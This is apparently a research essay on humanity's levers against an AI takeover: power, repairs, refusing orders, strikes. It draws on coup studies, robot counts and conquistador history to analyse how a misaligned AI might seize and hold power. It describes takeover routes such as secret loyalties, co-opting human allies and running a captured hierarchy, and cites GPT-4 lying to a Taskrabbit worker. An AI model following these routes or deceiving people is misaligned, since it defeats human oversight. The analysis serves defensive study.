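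Soldiers have other reasons to refuse when a ruler orders them to attack civilians. They may have relatives in the crowd, or expect to answer for the killings if the ruler falls. When about 70,000 people marched against the East German government in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, police and troops stood ready but didn't fire. In a study of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. Campaigns were also much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. Part of this correlation probably exists because soldiers are more willing to abandon a ruler who is already losing.

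Rulers can sometimes get around a refusal to obey orders. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. China's leaders replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people or more. Bahrain's rulers recruited many of their security forces from abroad, and in 2011 those forces cleared the protesters from the capital's Pearl Roundabout. Refusal therefore stops an order only if it spreads faster than the ruler can find people willing to obey.

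### Automated forces

The need for soldiers to fight and officials to govern has limited even dictators. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this need for human cooperation. If AI could do these jobs, a very small group could seize a state without persuading anyone else to help.

The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could deploy AI that is loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems, which might pass it on to the systems they help develop. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

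The plotters in the paper are human, but a misaligned AI would resemble an AI with a secret loyalty, in this case to its own aims. It might be harder to expose, because investigators could find a planted loyalty by checking who had tampered with the training, while misalignment can arise without any tampering.

Human plotters might also help a misaligned AI by accident. A commenter on the paper's online announcement argued that anyone attempting an AI-enabled coup would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. The AI could then keep the power. The commenter accepted that if the AI handed over power as instructed, that would be some evidence that its developers had succeeded in aligning it.

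A rough calculation shows how much the number of people could matter. Suppose a takeover needs 50 commanders to obey, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 obey is about 0.5%. If automation reduces the number of commanders to five, the chance that they all obey rises to 59%. Singh's research implies that commanders do not decide independently, so the real difference would probably be smaller.

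One remedy is to train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, including orders to help with a coup. This would restore some of the protection that people lose when robots replace soldiers. But it also requires trusting the AI to judge which orders are lawful, and in Christiano's scenario the commanders' problem was that their machines had stopped obeying. It might be safer to leave some essential tasks to people. An army that used only machines to fight would still need people's cooperation if human crews controlled its ammunition and fuel.

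### How far robots could replace people

As of late 2026, robots are far from replacing most of the people on whom these levers depend. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024. In 2023 there were 162 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers worldwide, and about 1,000 in South Korea. Most are mechanical arms that stay in a fixed place and repeat a few movements, such as those needed to weld car doors. They can't walk to a broken transformer and work out what is wrong with it.

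Humanoid robots might eventually do general repair work, but there are very few of them. Market researchers estimate that about 13,000 to 18,000 were shipped in 2025, and many of those went to laboratories or performed in shows. The American company Figure said its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, in one of the more impressive factory trials. Loading parts is still far from general repair.

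The number of humanoid robots could grow quickly. If companies shipped 15,000 in 2025 and doubled their shipments every year, total shipments would reach 20 million during 2035, which is roughly the number of soldiers in the world. If shipments quadrupled every year, the total would reach 20 million by the end of 2030. However, no manufacturer has shown that it can grow at either rate for that long. A robot that can load metal parts also can't replace a soldier.

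Military machines are already much more numerous. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. In December 2024, one of its brigades attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi using only ground robots and drones, though people prepared the machines and steered them from a distance. Software increasingly guides attack drones over the last stretch to their target, and having it fly them the whole way would be a fairly small step. People would still need to fit the explosives and change the batteries.

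The use of force may be automated well before machine repair, because an army can send a drone that will never come back, while a repair robot has to work on thousands of different machines without breaking them. If so, there could be a period when AI no longer needed soldiers to threaten people but still needed people to keep its machines running.

### Whether AI could maintain itself

AI hardware breaks down often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024. More than half came from faults in the chips or their memory. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, mainly by restarting the job, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times, but software can't replace a dead chip. If every fault in a chip or its memory were permanent, about 9% of the chips would fail each year, and half would have failed in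 a little over seven years.

Failures in other equipment would probably stop an unattended data centre much sooner. Pumps and cooling fans wear out, gas turbines need a steady fuel supply, and nuclear reactors need refuelling every 18 months to two years. An AI that lost all human help tomorrow would lose power at most of its sites within days or weeks, though solar panels and batteries could keep a few running for longer. Vermeer likewise assumed that an AI dangerous enough to justify his extreme measures might be able to run without human maintainers, which no existing system can do.

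Making new chips is even harder. TSMC has more than 80,000 employees, and its factories use machines from the Dutch company ASML that each contain over 100,000 parts. ASML itself relies on thousands of suppliers. To replace its chips without human help, an AI would need robots that could do much of this work.

Until then, as Cotra points out, an AI that seized power would have to keep some people working for it. It would need relatively few at first. If 40 large data centres each required 250 staff, the AI would need 10,000 people, plus those who supplied the electricity and fuel. Since most of its chips would last several years, it would have that long to build robots or get chip factories running again.

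These helpers might not know whom they were working for. In a test by METR in 2023, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website Taskrabbit to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, according to 80,000 Hours. A researcher had given GPT-4 a lot of help, and solving a puzzle is a much smaller job than repairing a power station. Still, an engineer who gets her instructions and salary online may have no way of telling whether a person sent them.

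An AI could also force people to work, but forced workers are unreliable. Prisoners who built V-2 rockets for Nazi Germany sabotaged some of them, even though guards hanged suspected saboteurs. An AI would struggle to tell a deliberately bad weld from a careless one until it had robots skilled enough to check. Until then, technicians would keep some power over it, as long as they knew what they were maintaining and could bear the consequences of stopping work.

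### The levers compared

| Lever | What it needs | With partial automation | With near-complete automation | Cost to a dependent society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power | Known sites, switches outside the AI's control, trained crews | Survives | Survives only where people can still reach the switches | Very high: every service at the site stops |
| Cutting network links | Control of all the site's connections | Survives | Weak if the AI can do what it needs on site | High, but quick to reverse |
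| Occupying sites | Loyal soldiers or police, and independent technicians | Survives | Fails if machines guard the sites | Moderate if technicians can keep other services running |
| Refusing orders | People in essential military posts who trust one another to refuse | Weakens as forces need fewer people | Gone, unless people keep some essential tasks | Low, but very dangerous for those who refuse |
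| Strikes | Workers who are hard to replace and can hold out | Stronger for a few technicians, weaker for most workers | Largely gone | High, and rising each day |
| Withholding repairs and construction | AI that still needs human hands | Survives | Gone once robots can maintain the power and chip supply | High: people's own services also break down |
| Holding land, food and fuel | Stocks and equipment that work without the AI | Survives | Survives, but only helps people to hold out | Low if people set supplies aside beforehand |

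These levers depend on one another more than the table suggests. Soldiers can't occupy a data centre if they have no fuel to get there, and technicians can't hold out for long without food. An AI might therefore disable several levers by taking control of one supply. But people could also protect several at once fairly cheaply. A few tens of thousands of soldiers and engineers, with their own radios, vehicles, fuel and food, could still cut the power or occupy the largest sites in a country where AI did nearly everything else.

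## Centralized and distributed societies as targets of conquest

An invader who captures a king may be able to rule through the king's officials, if they keep obeying. Niccolò Machiavelli thought this made some countries easier to hold, though not easier to conquer. In chapter 4 of *The Prince*, written around 1513, he compared two ways of governing a kingdom to explain why Persia did not revolt when Alexander the Great died soon after conquering it. His comparison bears on AI because automation could put much of a country's administration under a single chain of command.

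### Hard to conquer or hard to hold

Machiavelli's example of a centralized state was Ottoman Turkey, where one ruler governed through officials he appointed and moved around at will. They owed everything to him, so an invader would struggle to corrupt them. An official who did change sides would bring no followers, because the people had no particular affection for him. The invader would therefore have to win on the battlefield, but if he destroyed the army so completely that the ruler couldn't raise another, and then killed the ruling family, nobody would be left to lead a revolt. Machiavelli thought Persia under Darius had been a state of this kind.

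The king of France, by contrast, ruled among hereditary lords who had their own loyal subjects. Some lord always wanted a change and could let an invader in. After winning, though, the invader would have to deal with both the lords who had helped him and those he had beaten. Killing the king's family would not make the invader safe, because any remaining lord could start a new revolt. Machiavelli explained the frequent rebellions against Roman rule in Spain, France and Greece in the same way. He thought Rome's hold became secure only when people had forgotten their old principalities.

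A successful takeover requires both defeating a society and keeping control of it, since the takeover is incomplete while people can still remove the new ruler. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an invader has a 20% chance of defeating a centralized state and, if he does, a 90% chance of keeping it. In a distributed state, his chances are 60% and 30%. His overall chance is 18% in both, so a society can be easier to defeat without being easier to take over.

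Persia fits Machiavelli's account less well than he suggests, because Persian officials changed sides and some provinces resisted after the king was dead. Darius's governor in Babylon surrendered the city to Alexander in 331 BC and kept his post. Another governor murdered Darius the following year, and Alexander then spent about two years fighting local leaders in Central Asia.

### The Inca empire and the Mapuche

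In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro reached Cajamarca in northern Peru with 168 Spanish soldiers. The Inca emperor, Atahualpa, ruled perhaps ten million people and had just defeated his brother in a civil war. His army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. Pizarro invited him to a meeting, attacked his mostly unarmed escort and took him prisoner. The army did not counterattack. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020) suggests that the Inca soldiers were frightened by the unfamiliar weapons and feared for the emperor's life.

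For about eight months the Spaniards gave orders through their prisoner, and his subjects brought them a huge ransom in gold and silver. They executed him in July 1533 and entered the capital, Cuzco, that November with help from his Inca enemies. They then ruled through another member of the royal family, Manco Inca. In 1536 he escaped and besieged Cuzco for about ten months. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the city. He withdrew to the mountains, where his successors kept a small independent state until 1572, when the Spaniards captured and executed the last of them, Túpac Amaru. The Spaniards had seized the centre of the empire in one year but took nearly 40 more to end organised Inca resistance.

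The Mapuche of southern Chile lived in independent groups of related families and chose war leaders when they needed them, so the Spaniards had no emperor to capture. Pedro de Valdivia, who had served under Pizarro, began founding towns in their territory in 1550. In December 1553 the Mapuche killed him and all of the roughly 50 Spaniards with him. The Mapuche leader, Lautaro, had learned how the Spaniards fought while he was Valdivia's servant. The Spaniards captured and executed another war leader, Caupolicán, in 1558, but the Mapuche chose new leaders and fought on.

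In December 1598 the Mapuche killed a second governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, and within about six years the Spaniards had lost seven towns. Loyola had captured Túpac Amaru in Peru, where taking that one man prisoner had been enough to finish off a state. No Mapuche leader was that important. Spain eventually kept a permanent army of up to 2,000 soldiers on the frontier, more than ten times Pizarro's force at Cajamarca. In 1641 it accepted the Biobío River as the border. The Mapuche lost their independence only when the Chilean army occupied their land between 1861 and 1883.

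The Mapuche had other advantages besides having no central ruler. They lived in wet, forested country far from Spain's main bases, and they soon learned to fight on horseback. Their land also offered less treasure than Peru, so Spain had less reason to pay for its conquest. Related groups farther north had no emperor either, yet the Spaniards subdued them fairly quickly.

### Native allies in Mexico

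Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The Aztec empire was closer to Machiavelli's France than to his Turkey, because its capital, Tenochtitlan, and two allied cities collected tribute from many others, most of which kept their own rulers. Cortés took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage and tried to govern through him, as Pizarro would later do with Atahualpa. This worked for some months, but then the Aztecs chose a new ruler and drove out the Spaniards, who suffered heavy losses.

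Cortés returned in 1521 with an army that was nearly all native. According to Kokotajlo's essay, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors took part in the final assault, so around 1% of the force was Spanish. *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood* (Hariri, 2012) cites much lower figures of 6,000 warriors from the city of Tlaxcala and fewer than 350 Spaniards, but these probably describe Cortés's first march on the capital, not the siege. Either way, he could not have taken the city without people who resented Aztec rule.

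Machiavelli would have expected discontented lords to let Cortés in and then make the country very hard to hold. But Spain broke its treaties with its allies and still ruled Mexico for 300 years. The allies were rivals with no common leader, and Spain let many local rulers keep their positions. Epidemics also killed most of the native population over the following century, so it is difficult to tell how hard the country would otherwise have been to hold.

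### Kokotajlo's argument and the role of disease

Kokotajlo asks how large an advantage a conqueror needs, not whether centralized societies are easier to conquer. He concludes that a small force can occasionally take over a large region quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the region and is divided by infighting. Its technology and strategy have to be better than its opponents', but not by very much. He infers that an AI might not need godlike abilities to take over the world.

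His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who in 1506 helped plan Portugal's seizure of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and by 1513 had largely carried it out. He usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo thinks experience and diplomatic skill explain much of the conquerors' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors could have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them, given them his equipment and gone home.

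Many historians give disease a larger role in the American conquests. Matthew Restall, for example, considers epidemics and native disunity more important than Spanish weapons. In Peru, an epidemic, probably of smallpox, killed the previous emperor and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived. The struggle for the throne that followed became the civil war that Atahualpa had just won. Disease may therefore have weakened the top of the Inca hierarchy as well as killing its subjects.

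Matthew Barnett, who raised this objection in the comments on Kokotajlo's essay, also pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. African societies had no great technological advantage over the Aztecs and Incas, but Africans had some immunity to the diseases Europeans carried.

Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, the Spaniards would still have been vastly outnumbered. Allowing for disease might reduce the region such a force could take over from 10,000 times its own size to 1,000 times, which would still be remarkable. Barnett thought this calculation missed the main effect, which is that a state that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command, so its power may fall by much more than its population. Kokotajlo answered that closer to half the population had died by the time of the conquests,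 and that the Black Death had not let small bands of adventurers take over Europe.

The order of events in Mexico gives each of them some support. Smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had found his most important allies and taken Moctezuma hostage, so he didn't need an epidemic to get that far. But the Aztecs then expelled him, and he won only after smallpox had spread through their capital. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might apply only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave in June 2020, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

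Albuquerque is his best example against the argument about disease, because neither plague nor civil war helped Albuquerque. But Albuquerque took ports and did not try to govern the empires behind them. His success shows that a small force can seize valuable points on a network, which is much less than ruling everyone who depends on that network.

The conquistadors had some large failures, although Kokotajlo argues that they did not have many and that he therefore did not choose only the successes. Hernando de Soto, who had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men. He took one chief after another hostage, but each controlled only a small area, and the expedition conquered nothing. De Soto died in 1542, and about half of his men eventually reached Mexico. Spain also did not defeat the last independent kingdom of the Maya, who had long been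 divided into many small states, until 1697.

These failures suggest that the quickest conquests depended largely on capturing a hierarchy. They don't show how much, because the cases also differ in disease, terrain, wealth and the invaders' determination. A few examples can establish that officials sometimes obey a captive ruler and that a people with no ruler can hold out for centuries, but it would take many more to find out which kind of society usually resists conquest better.

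### Older states and European colonization

Hariri compared 111 present-day countries outside Europe. His main aim was to show that those with a long history of statehood before 1500 tend to be less democratic today. He argued that this was because older states had been better at keeping Europeans out, so he had to test that as well. He measured each country's history of statehood with an existing index, which gives a score for every half-century from the year 1. The score is the product of three numbers, which reflect:

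- whether there was a government above the level of a tribe, with partial credit for a chiefdom;
- whether that government was local or foreign;
- how much of the country's present territory it ruled.

Hariri added up the scores for periods up to the year 1500, giving less weight to earlier ones. On the resulting scale, China scores 0.91 and the United States scores zero.

Countries with older states were much less likely to become European colonies. Hariri estimated that a country whose score was one standard deviation (0.32) higher was about 35 to 44 percentage points less likely to be colonized, depending on which other factors he controlled for. He also estimated that such a country spent about 64 to 92 fewer years under colonial rule. These figures are rough, partly because his method assumes the effect is linear. Taken literally, that would mean that moving from the bottom of the scale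 to the top lowers the chance of colonization by more than 100 percentage points.

Hariri offers several reasons for the pattern. A single government can make decisions quickly and coordinate the defence. Independent tribes may each leave the fighting to the others, and an invader can set them against one another. The peoples of Brazil fought the Portuguese fiercely but fought each other just as much. In North America, English settlers joined the Narragansetts against the Pequots and later the Mohegans against the Narragansetts. Japan, by contrast, expelled European merchants and missionaries, and China restricted European traders to a single licensed guild. Hariri regards the Aztec and Inca empires as young states that failed to present a united front.

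Hariri's results could partly reflect advantages of early farming other than statehood. Older states tend to be in places where people took up farming early, which also gave those people more time to develop weapons, dense populations and immunity to disease. Hariri used the date when farming began to predict each state's age, so his main estimates could attribute some effects of these advantages to statehood. In a further test that controlled for farming, disease, distance, resources and population density, adding the age of the state raised the share of variation in colonization that he could explain from 26% to 35%, so state history still seemed to matter.

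In *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*, Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein (2012) found weaker evidence for the effect of states in particular. They also used 111 countries, 92 of which Western European powers had colonized. After they controlled for distance from Europe, latitude and malaria, a longer history of statehood predicted a lower chance of colonization, but the result was only marginally significant. It disappeared when they added the age of farming and the level of technology in 1500, and only the age of farming remained significant. In the later version, *Who was colonized and when?*, Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman (2016) conclude that societies with older farming, older states and better technology were less likely to be colonized, and tended to be colonized later if they were. The three usually occurred together, so it is hard to say how much of the protection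 came from having a state.

Conquest also depended on which societies colonizers chose to target. *Land productivity and colonization*, a study of 136 countries, finds that the natural productivity of the land influenced colonization. Seven of the 19 countries that Ertan and colleagues count as never colonized by Western Europe, including Georgia and Uzbekistan, had been under Russian rule.

None of this research directly tests Machiavelli's comparison, because the index measures whether a country had a state, not how centralized it was. Machiavelli's Turkey and France would both score highly. India is a more useful case because its civilization was ancient, but the Mughal emperors never imposed a uniform central administration. Hariri thinks local disunity helped European traders establish themselves there and eventually rule. The studies also leave out the Mapuche, because they count Chile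 as one colonized country.

### Seizing, holding and resisting

The cases seem to conflict on which societies are easier to conquer, but they are easier to reconcile if we consider separately how easily an invader could seize power, how easily he could keep it, and whether the society could resist as a whole.

| Society | Seizing power | Keeping it | Resisting as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persia, from 334 BC | Hard: Alexander had to win several major battles | Easy in most provinces | Strong until Darius's army was beaten |
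| Inca empire, from 1532 | Easy, just after a civil war | Fairly easy in the centre, slow at the edges | Strong in 1536, but too late |
| Aztec empire, from 1519 | Hard without native allies | Easy, though epidemics had killed most people | Weak: many cities joined the invader |
| Mapuche, from 1550 | Possible only town by town | Very hard | Strong when groups chose joint war leaders |
| Japan and China, 1500s to 1700s | Europeans did not manage it | Never tested | Strong |

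A hierarchy seems to have helped whoever controlled it. While the ruler was free and his officials were loyal, they could organise a defence that separate tribes could not. Once an invader controlled the top, the same officials could collect taxes and keep order for him. Hariri found this among the countries that Europeans did colonize. Where they met an older state, they were more likely to govern through its existing institutions, because that was easier than building new ones. (His evidence on this point is less solid, since he had a direct measure of such indirect rule for only 33 former British colonies and estimated it for the rest.)

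In the contest model, a strong hierarchy therefore raises people's resistance, R, but also raises the access, *a*, that an attacker gains by capturing the top. Automation could reduce the resistance without reducing the access. If AI replaced the officials of a centralized state, the chain of command would remain, but people might no longer be able to use it to organise resistance. A misaligned AI that ran the administration could take over a working hierarchy without the kind of military victory Alexander needed over Persia. Machiavelli thought a sultan's servants were hard to corrupt because they depended on him, but that protection would be gone if the servants were copies of the hostile AI.

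Kokotajlo describes a takeover in which people still do the fighting. In his scenario, a human faction with AI advisers defeats its rivals, and by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers. They use the people who obey them to put down those who don't, much as the Spaniards used one native army against another. This could happen in a centralized or a divided society, but an AI would recruit allies more easily where people were already divided.

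Breaking an automated state into many independent ones would therefore not be enough to protect people. A hostile AI might no longer be able to seize everything at once, but each town or country could decide to leave the fighting to its neighbours. The Mapuche avoided this problem because groups that could feed and arm themselves also agreed on joint leaders in wartime. Towns that each ran their own AI would need to do the same. Otherwise a hostile system could make a deal with a few of them and use them against the rest, as Cortés used Tlaxcala against Tenochtitlan.
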